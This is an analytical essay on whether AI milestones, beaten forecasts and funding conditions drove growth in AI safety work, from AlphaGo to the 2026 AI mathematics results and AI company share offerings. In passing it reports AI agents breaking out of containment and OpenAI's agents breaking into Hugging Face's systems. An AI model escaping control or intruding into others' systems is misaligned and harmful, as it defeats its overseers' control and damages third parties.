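Among insiders, the responses to GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are fairly consistent with the idea that systems that appear more general lead to more safety work. GPT-3, which appeared general, has at least a plausible link to the new organisations of 2021, while the narrower AlphaFold 2 has none.

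AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a counterexample. It is not one of the twelve milestones, but it demonstrated a general method more clearly than AlphaGo did. Given only the rules, it reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with less than 24 hours of practice at each. DeepMind had announced it by January 2018, yet McAleese's list has only two technical safety organisations from that year and none from 2019. Adding Redwood Research, which may have started in 2019, would still not amount to a surge. GPT-2 is a second problem, since Kokotajlo's description covers both GPT-2 and GPT-3, but no new growth followed GPT-2. Generality may have mattered only when combined with high ability at things people care about, since AlphaZero still only played board games and GPT-2 did most tasks badly. However, that is a different explanation and is harder to test.

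Generality explains how outsiders reacted only if one also considers access. GPT-3 could already do many kinds of task in 2020, yet the public hardly reacted, and ChatGPT was no more general than the models behind it. But ChatGPT let far more people see that breadth for themselves. A teacher could try it on lesson plans and a lawyer on contracts, and each could then ask about something else. Direct use may therefore have influenced people partly by making generality visible, so ChatGPT's effect can't be divided neatly between direct use and generality.

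### Rating generality without knowing the outcome

A milestone can seem more general in hindsight if safety work grew after it. On its current *AlphaGo* page, Google DeepMind credits the program with having "inspired a new era of AI systems". In March 2016, however, Google said it was still a long way from a machine that could flexibly do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Anyone who rated AlphaGo from today's page would find it more general than its makers did at the time. Hindsight can also make a milestone seem less general. If a wave of safety hiring had followed AlphaFold 2, people might now describe it as the moment when AI moved beyond games.

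A fairer rule would use only statements made after the milestone became public and before the first sign of the response they are supposed to explain, such as a grant, a resignation or a new organisation. The person doing the rating should:

- rate the finished system and its method separately;
- keep the views of insiders apart from those of outsiders;
- leave out the developer's own claims, since companies like to advertise breadth;
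- search the same kinds of publication for every milestone, and count statements that it was narrow as well as statements that it was general;
- record "unknown", rather than "narrow", if nobody discussed the question.

This rule excludes a lot of the evidence. Page gave his talk after Google had bought DeepMind, so his enthusiasm can't count as a cause of the purchase. The descriptions of Deep Blue as brute force came about twenty years too late to count. Karnofsky's post announced a response to AI progress, so it is good evidence of a link between the two but not an independent rating. Kokotajlo may have written his comment after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

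AlphaGo's apparent generality can be rated most fairly, because experts discussed it in January 2016, before the match and most of that year's new safety work. Rossi, Selman and Yudkowsky all thought the method was important beyond Go, while Marcus stressed how little the finished program could do. On this evidence, its rating among insiders would be "general method, narrow system". A fair rating of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 would need similar discussions from 2020, before Anthropic and ChatGPT could influence people's views.

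## How far each milestone beat expert forecasts

Forecasters recorded their predictions before they knew the outcome, so these predictions avoid the hindsight problem that makes generality hard to rate. If surprise explains why some milestones led to more AI safety work than others, the milestones that beat forecasts by the widest margin should have led to the most growth.

### Two measures of surprise

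The simpler measure is how many years early a milestone came, which is the median forecast year minus the year it happened. The median forecast is the year by which forecasters thought the milestone was as likely as not to have happened. A milestone forecast for 2035 that happens in 2025 is ten years early.

The other measure uses the probability, p, that forecasters had given to the outcome that occurred. The surprise is −log₂(p), measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half has one bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. An outcome with five bits of surprise is as unlikely as five heads in a row from a fair coin.

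The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, so their surprise was −log₂(0.023), or about 5.4 bits. The experts had given it 8.6%, so their surprise was about 3.5 bits. Three other questions were about scores on standard AI tests.

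| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| Score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |

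The two measures can disagree when forecasters are very unsure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027. If machines did so in 2027, they would be 20 years early, but the surprise would be only 3.3 bits.

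Surprise also depends on when people made the forecast. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), which opened two years after the tournament, had a median forecast of December 2025 from 21 forecasters. The July 2025 result came about five months before that date. The question also required a model that the public could use, which is harder than winning gold with an unreleased one. By the time the result came, most of the surprise was gone for people who followed AI closely.

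### The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early

In early 2016, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to take another decade or more. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) names one expert who had made this forecast, Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone and was quoted in *Wired*. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim. About a year before the news, Michael Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage had also publicly called Coulom too pessimistic.

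Yudkowsky described AlphaGo as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. This is a different claim from saying that experts were surprised, and the record of earlier programs doesn't support it well. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Progress slowed after his prediction, so the same calculation in 2014 would probably have given a later date, but Brundage doubted that it would have been ten years away. Extending trends also worked well in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where an algorithm that did only this beat individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

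Much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from computing power. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. With a gap of 800 points, the stronger player wins about 99 games in 100. Brundage estimated that the version with a single graphics chip was only slightly better than the best earlier programs.

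DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. Coulom's forecast may have been reasonable for the small teams and modest hardware that Go programs had relied on until then. But Brundage points out that AlphaGo beat existing programs even without its look-ahead search, which suggests that its neural networks were also a real advance. He had no test of the older programs on equally powerful machines, so it is unclear how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware.

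In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, which she dates to AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in 2017. This slow progress could still have ended in a jump, but together with Yamashita's projection, it suggests that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early rather than ten.

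Most of that surprise came in January 2016, when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. The match against Lee Sedol in March had a far bigger audience but was easier to predict. The day before it began, Brundage extended the relationship between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating to allow for more thinking time per move. That adjustment alone put AlphaGo at about Lee's level, and Brundage gave it "a very good chance" of winning. Even someone who gave AlphaGo a 50% chance would have had only one bit of surprise from the result.

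### The mathematics result of June 2022

Forecasters missed by much more in 2022, but few people outside the field noticed. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of how well AI would do on four tests, including MATH. He recruited forecasters through a prediction platform and paid them for accuracy. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected that to rise to 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025.

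On 30 June 2022, the last day the forecast covered, Google announced that its model Minerva had solved 50.3% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, roughly the score forecasters had predicted for 2025. Scores on MMLU also beat the forecast, at 67.5% instead of 57.1%. But on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading inputs, the best system scored 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Ability improved faster than expected while robustness lagged, which is a reason for concern about safety even if neither figure is alarming alone.

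The forecasters, whose prizes worked out at only about $20 per person per question, were not alone in underestimating progress. Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. It gave about a 75% chance that the score would still be below 50.3% in 2026. Steinhardt himself had found even the prediction for 2025 surprisingly high. In his follow-up a year later, *AI forecasting two years in*, he wrote that the experts he talked to had underestimated progress as well.

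The response was mostly a discussion among specialists. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) was an invited talk on the subject at a workshop on AI and mathematics. There was no visible change in public concern or in the founding of safety organisations. A score of 50.3% could surprise only the very few people who knew what the test was, what earlier systems had scored and what forecasters had expected.

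### ChatGPT and the date of human-level AI

Neither measure works for ChatGPT, because there is no known prior forecast of a chatbot with its abilities. OpenAI's staff bet only on how many people would use it. For people who followed language models, the informative results had come five months earlier, when Minerva and the MMLU scores beat forecasts. ChatGPT changed the minds of some experts, such as Bengio, but he hadn't recorded a probability beforehand, so his surprise can't be calculated in bits.

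AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

That small change between 2016 and 2022 is hard to reconcile with the idea that impressive results shorten experts' timelines. GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 all appeared in that period, yet the median moved by only one year. The surveys can't be used to measure AlphaGo's effect on timelines, because the first took place in the same year as the match and there is no earlier survey for comparison.

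The 13-year shift can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone either. Grace and colleagues list the other events between the 2022 and 2023 surveys: the releases of GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely signed open letters on AI risk, and the first steps towards regulation in several countries. A researcher who gave an earlier date may have been responding to any of these, or to colleagues who had already changed their minds, and Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

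The shift is odd because forecasts for specific tasks barely changed. The researchers predicted when AI would manage 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved by an average of only one year, with eleven moving later. If the researchers had reasoned from new evidence about what AI could do, these forecasts would probably have changed more. Perhaps they thought progress would speed up later on, or perhaps the general mood had changed more than their detailed expectations.

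The dates also depend heavily on the question's wording. When asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, respondents gave a median of 2116, about 70 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. People asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. But both are below the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the move towards earlier dates is probably real. Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part.

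### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were soon wrong by a much larger margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

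The gap was wider still for problems that nobody had solved. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a forecast of 2050 for AI solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers with a median forecast of about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that median.

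Todd had given that result a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, which is 3.8 bits of surprise. He thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were solved completely and another 27% in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing time on OpenAI's premium chatbot service and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps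 the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

Short-term forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most one-year predictions in a survey about 2025 were close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. The survey was popular with people who expected AI to speed up its own development, so they may have been readier than most to predict fast progress. Still, their forecasts show that people who follow the trend closely can predict the timing of a result that arrives decades before the average AI researcher expects it.

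### The response to the 2026 results

If surprise alone can expand the safety field, these results should expand it. The available counts of papers and organisations end before the autumn, so it is too soon to check for growth. Pew's latest poll, in June, also came before most of the results.

Mathematicians' early reactions were dramatic, but like the fears about jobs that followed earlier milestones, they mostly expressed worry about a profession rather than about loss of control. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction" and that mathematical research would have to change massively. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in two solutions to very different problems. djbinder compares mathematicians with the Go professionals who lived through AlphaGo, except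 that Go players can still compete with each other, while a theorem needs proving only once. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did connect the results to safety. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues agreed that a good time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people respond by naming a new feat that would change their minds. Measured in bits, these events were enormously surprising by the sceptics' old standards, but people who never wrote down a forecast can decide afterwards that they weren't surprising.

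In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists had increasingly been pressing AI companies to pace their progress and work out alignment, though he gave no numbers. His new university course on the theory of alignment is an example of actual safety work, but he announced it before that post, so the October results can't have prompted it.

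AI researchers also seem more willing to slow AI development than before. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The comparison is rough because the questions and respondents differed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of AI progress in mathematics, since worry about AI risk had already surged in September 2026 for other reasons.

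### Shorter timelines without more concern

The surveys that recorded the 13-year shift also provide the best evidence on whether surprise makes researchers care more about safety. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of researchers in 2023 thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, a share only slightly larger than in 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% in both years. The share who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

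More than half of the researchers considered alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A shorter timeline evidently doesn't persuade a typical researcher that safety is urgent. The 2024 jump in safety papers must therefore have come from a minority who did change their minds, or from authors with other reasons to write them.

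The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is consistent with this. Participants who had made more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than less accurate ones. The accuracy scores covered climate, weapons and other subjects as well as AI, so this isn't a direct test of how people react when AI surprises them. But it gives no reason to expect that people who are wrong about AI's progress will be more worried about it.

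Even the effect on timelines is uneven. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the institute's panel of experts and superforecasters still had a median forecast of 2050 for human-level AI in spring 2026. The panel's definition required AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Olympiad gold and the early jump on FrontierMath had already happened by then, but most of the proofs of open problems came later.

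Specialist forecasters respond faster, but not necessarily to the most spectacular results. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Even the one who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The reason they gave for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than the hundreds of mathematical problems AI had solved in the preceding weeks. They already worked on AI risk, so the change in their forecasts didn't bring anyone new into the field.

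Surprise therefore seems to change timelines somewhat more reliably than it changes the amount of safety work, although the evidence for timelines among AI researchers in general rests mainly on one large shift, of 13 years, between 2022 and 2023. The MATH result and Olympiad gold both clearly beat forecasts, but neither led to visible growth in safety work above trend. ChatGPT did lead to such growth, but the evidence that it beat expert forecasts is limited. Researchers can revise a forecast in a few minutes, while moving into safety work usually requires a job, a grant or a supervisor who agrees.

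## Whether funders, researchers and organisations were ready

Jobs, grants and training places exist only if someone has already raised money and set up organisations. Nobody had done this for AI safety when Deep Blue won in 1997, but many people had by the time ChatGPT was released in 2022. Even if the two had alarmed the public equally, they could have led to very different amounts of safety work.

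### Theories of resources and timing

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, argued that money and organisation matter more to social movements than grievances do. Most American sociologists in the 1970s explained movements by their members' grievances. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that any society has enough discontent to support a movement, as long as someone organises the movement well and an established group backs it. One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Older people surely needed help with medical bills, but they didn't form groups to demand it. The trade-union federation AFL-CIO created a lobbying group to organise them, and only after a bill was already before Congress.

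McCarthy and Zald also distinguished a movement, which they defined as a set of preferences for changing society, from the organisations that try to bring the change about. This distinction suits AI safety well, because worry about AI is widespread but the organised field employs very few people. According to their theory, the field's size depends mainly on what donors and employers do. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, also emphasised organisation but gave more weight to political opportunity, and still left some room for discontent.

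Political opportunity is central to the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory of government decisions. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), Kingdon held that a major policy change needs a problem that has people's attention, a workable proposal, and politicians with a motive to adopt it. These three develop separately and meet only during a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone has used them.

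A proposal usually has to exist before the window opens, because attention moves on before anyone can design one. Advocates therefore spend years adjusting their ideas until specialists find them feasible and the cost looks tolerable. Then, in Kingdon's words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Politicians are also more likely to stay interested in a problem if they know a solution exists.

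Kingdon's theory is easy to apply too loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report complaints that researchers often fail to define or measure its main concepts. It is easy to identify a policy window after a policy has passed, so a fair test has to look at what was in place before each milestone.

### Four milestones and what was in place

| Milestone | Organisations | Money | Arguments and people |
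|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | None | None | Fiction and some scientific speculation |
| Watson, February 2011 | A handful of small groups | A few private donors, including Thiel and Tallinn | Mostly informal essays, with little support from AI researchers |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Several small institutes, plus the new company OpenAI | Musk's $10 million, and Open Philanthropy about to expand | *Superintelligence* and a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico |
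| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Dozens of groups | Several established funders, one of which had just collapsed | About 400 full-time workers, and training programmes for newcomers |

Readiness increased from each of these milestones to the next, and the strongest growth in safety work followed the last. This is weaker evidence that readiness mattered than it looks, because almost everything else about AI also increased between 1997 and 2022. Investment, news coverage or the abilities of the systems would fit the same four cases.

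Milestones that came close together, such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 or Minerva and ChatGPT, are a better test because the field was about equally ready for both. Readiness can't explain why people responded differently to the two milestones in each pair. At most, it is necessary for a milestone to have an effect.

That condition was missing when Watson won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell held a conversation with the Singularity Institute that month. GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, later led Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main funder. He was therefore already looking at the field by then, but he decided against supporting it. In 2012 he published a long critique of the institute, which included two points that Watson's win would not have answered.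 He doubted that advanced AI would have to be an "agent" that acts on its own, rather than a "tool" that only answers questions. He also noticed that hardly any experts endorsed the institute's arguments, and took this to mean that they knew of good objections.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority is the best available test of AlphaGo's influence on funders. Karnofsky announced the decision less than two months after the match and explained his reasons at length. By 2023 the foundation had given $330 million to the field, according to Campos and Schiff.

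Holden Karnofsky's fullest account of how his view of AI risk changed is *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an essay Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. He first heard the arguments for it in 2007. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and began to suspect that their colleagues had no strong objections to these arguments, and that most were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy started a brief investigation in January 2014.

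The largest change came later that year with *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message resembled what the Singularity Institute had been arguing without much success. Instead, it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak, and no AI researcher used Karnofsky's own argument about tools and agents.

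Open Philanthropy then paused its investigation to wait for the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The conference convinced Karnofsky that experts were not holding back a strong rebuttal. By early 2015 he considered the risk real, but he still worried that the publicity and Musk's gift might have left too little for another donor to do. Over the rest of the year, the foundation studied who was working on the problem, and he came to expect transformative AI much sooner than he had before.

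Karnofsky published the essay six months after the AlphaGo match, but he doesn't mention AlphaGo or any other DeepMind program in it. He does mention the general excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which were AlphaGo's two main methods. DeepMind's work had contributed to that excitement. Reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and both methods made it hard to see how a system reached its decisions.

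In May 2016 Karnofsky had listed AlphaGo among recent advances, but said it was debatable whether the result was surprising. A companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the case for spending money on these risks without mentioning AlphaGo in its main text. He judged causes by how important they were, how much others neglected them, and whether anyone could make progress on them. His main doubt about AI risk had long been whether progress was possible. He now thought that transformative AI might arrive soon enough for present-day research to matter, and conversations with researchers had turned up technical problems that people could already work on.

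The match could still have helped in a way that Karnofsky didn't notice. In the couple of months before the announcement, his staff asked 35 AI researchers for their views, deliberately including likely critics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Some of these conversations probably took place during or soon after the match, when researchers may have been unusually open to talking about powerful AI. But the staff may also have met fewer sceptics because a few high-profile researchers whom they expected to be sceptical declined to talk.

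Karnofsky was describing what changed his own mind, which people don't always know. But he had little reason to leave out AlphaGo, since his readers would have easily understood the example. The causes he names all date from 2015 or earlier, before DeepMind made AlphaGo public. Open Philanthropy would very probably have made the same decision that year without AlphaGo.

### The first large grants

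Open Philanthropy had also funded the field before AlphaGo. In 2015 it added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which Musk mostly paid for. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the programme funded 37 projects, about eight of which were below the cut-off until the extra money arrived. The foundation thought its money had probably made little difference to the programme's effect on the field, because the programme would have gone ahead anyway. It had also become more concerned about applicants relabelling their existing research as safety work.

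When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, it had more money than places to spend it. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and he considered senior staff time scarcer than funds. Musk, the largest earlier donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI. Even a very persuasive milestone would have affected grants only slowly, because the foundation first had to find or create organisations to support.

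The first big grant after the announcement went to someone already involved, Russell, whose agreement with *Superintelligence* had impressed Karnofsky two years earlier. In August 2016 the foundation awarded $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with Russell as its leader, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). The foundation hoped an academic centre would help establish safety research as a field and make it easier for other researchers to enter.

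The grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was much larger, at $30 million over three years. That was $10 million a year, more than the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016. But Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. When OpenAI asked for money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work.

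Open Philanthropy wanted influence inside a company that might build transformative AI, and its advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. AlphaGo may have strengthened DeepMind's reputation, but Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, with which it had close ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

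### The collapse of FTX before ChatGPT

By 2022, newcomers had many more ways into the field. Campos and Schiff describe online courses, fellowships and programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers. Funders had supported these partly because universities offered no standard degree or career path in AI safety.

Funding, however, had just shrunk. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had launched a charitable arm, the Future Fund, in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. AI risk was one of the fund's main funding areas. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments in the same areas while it decided how much more selective to be.

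Someone who wanted to start a safety organisation after trying ChatGPT that December therefore faced more difficulty getting a grant than they would have six months earlier. This may partly explain why fewer technical organisations started in 2023 than in 2022, even though interest in AI was surging. The number of research papers still increased. Professors and company researchers who already had salaries could change subject without a grant from FTX or Open Philanthropy.

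Resource mobilisation theory explains this difference well, but there are other possible causes. Many of the people best able to start a technical organisation may already have done so in 2021 and 2022. Campos and Schiff also describe a sudden demand for the field's few experts after ChatGPT. A funder can pay for more training places within months, but people take years to gain enough experience to lead a research group.

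### Government money in 2023

Britain's response to ChatGPT illustrates Kingdon's theory. When the government announced its £100 million taskforce in April 2023, it said the taskforce would help the country build and adopt safe AI. The money could have gone mostly to capabilities, as South Korea's did after AlphaGo. But in June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just called for a slower race towards extremely powerful AI, to lead the taskforce. By September Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were on its advisory board, and it was working with two American safety organisations, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety. In November, at the first international AI Safety Summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

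All three of Kingdon's conditions were present. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed had made AI a prominent problem. Ministers wanted Britain to have a leading role in the technology. The field also had a specific proposal to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. ARC Evals had already done this with GPT-4, so officials could see what such a test involved and hire or consult people who had run one.

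The £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, more than known funders gave to AI safety worldwide in 2024. The British money covered more than one year, so the yearly amounts were closer than these totals. Still, no private donor had responded to ChatGPT on the same scale.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and Christiano later became its head of safety. The political mood then changed. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both kept testing models. By then they had staff, budgets and relationships with AI companies, so abolishing them was harder than ignoring a proposal would have been.

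### Whether the money or the milestones came first

The British case suggests that a milestone can put to use people, plans and money that are already in place. Philanthropy fits this pattern less well. Open Philanthropy had money available in 2016, but a book and a conference persuaded Karnofsky to spend it on AI risk. The foundation's grants for technical safety fell after ChatGPT's release.

Some critics consider donors the real cause of the field's growth. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued that wealthy effective altruists built the field from above and paid to spread its warnings. McCarthy and Zald allowed for something similar, writing that "issue entrepreneurs" may define, create and manipulate discontent. Campos and Schiff also describe the field as an elite-led project, more like the nuclear safety community than a mass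 movement, and think the importance of Open Philanthropy's money is difficult to overstate.

The field's history up to 2022 supports much of this. The field grew in 2015 and 2016 after Musk's gift, and new organisations appeared in 2021 as grants rose sharply. Donors are a less convincing explanation for what happened later. By 2026, most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences had no known tie to the field's organisations or funders. Many of these papers presumably built on research that donors had paid for, but donors didn't recruit their authors directly.

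Knowing who paid for a movement doesn't show whether its concerns are justified. Older Americans did need help with medical bills, even though a union federation organised them. A donor can spread a warning because it is profitable or fashionable, or because the donor has good reason to believe it.

The field's readiness was partly a product of earlier milestones. Progress in deep learning helped to change Karnofsky's mind, and concern about Google's purchase of DeepMind was one reason for the founding of OpenAI. But *Superintelligence* grew out of more than a decade of discussion between Bostrom and people around the Singularity Institute, most of it before AlexNet. The main donors had also made their money outside AI. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provided most of Open Philanthropy's funds, co-founded Facebook, and Tallinn's wealth came from Skype and later from cryptocurrency.

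People in the safety field also helped bring about some milestones. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to the Singularity Institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Some people in the field think Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up AI by helping the company succeed. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant at least bought some influence over safety. If safety donors helped fund the companies behind AlphaGo and ChatGPT, AI milestones and safety work could have increased together without any milestone changing anyone's mind.

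### Gifts from AI companies' shareholders

AI companies may soon provide much more of the field's money, but Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still a major funder. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety organisation Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. OpenAI could do this at short notice because a donor had already paid for Redwood's staff.

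Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. He compares this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The figure is a projection and covers all causes, but about 0.3% of it would equal everything that known funders gave to AI safety in 2024.

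Anthropic took the first step in November 2026, when it went public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. A month earlier, the company had promised at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, according to Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. A 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. The Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

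It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI safety. Pollard reports that nonprofits in areas from global health to animal welfare also hope for donations, and that people are still unsure what the new donors want to support. Safety organisations may have an advantage because some of the donors have worked with them for years. But more money won't quickly produce experienced researchers, and a shortage of them already limited the field after ChatGPT.

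The money also creates a conflict of interest. Stan calls independent scrutiny of leading AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A safety organisation that found a serious flaw in Anthropic's models could lower the value of the shares that pay for its work. Even without pressure from donors, the field would be exposed to a fall in AI stocks, much as it was to the collapse of FTX in 2022.

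The gifts will make it harder to judge how AI's mathematical proofs affect the field. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, about six months after the largest wave of proofs. If safety work grows quickly that year, the growth will follow both the proofs and the new money, just as growth in 2021 followed both GPT-3 and a rise in the price of Ethereum.

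## Who warned about the risks, and why some warnings spread

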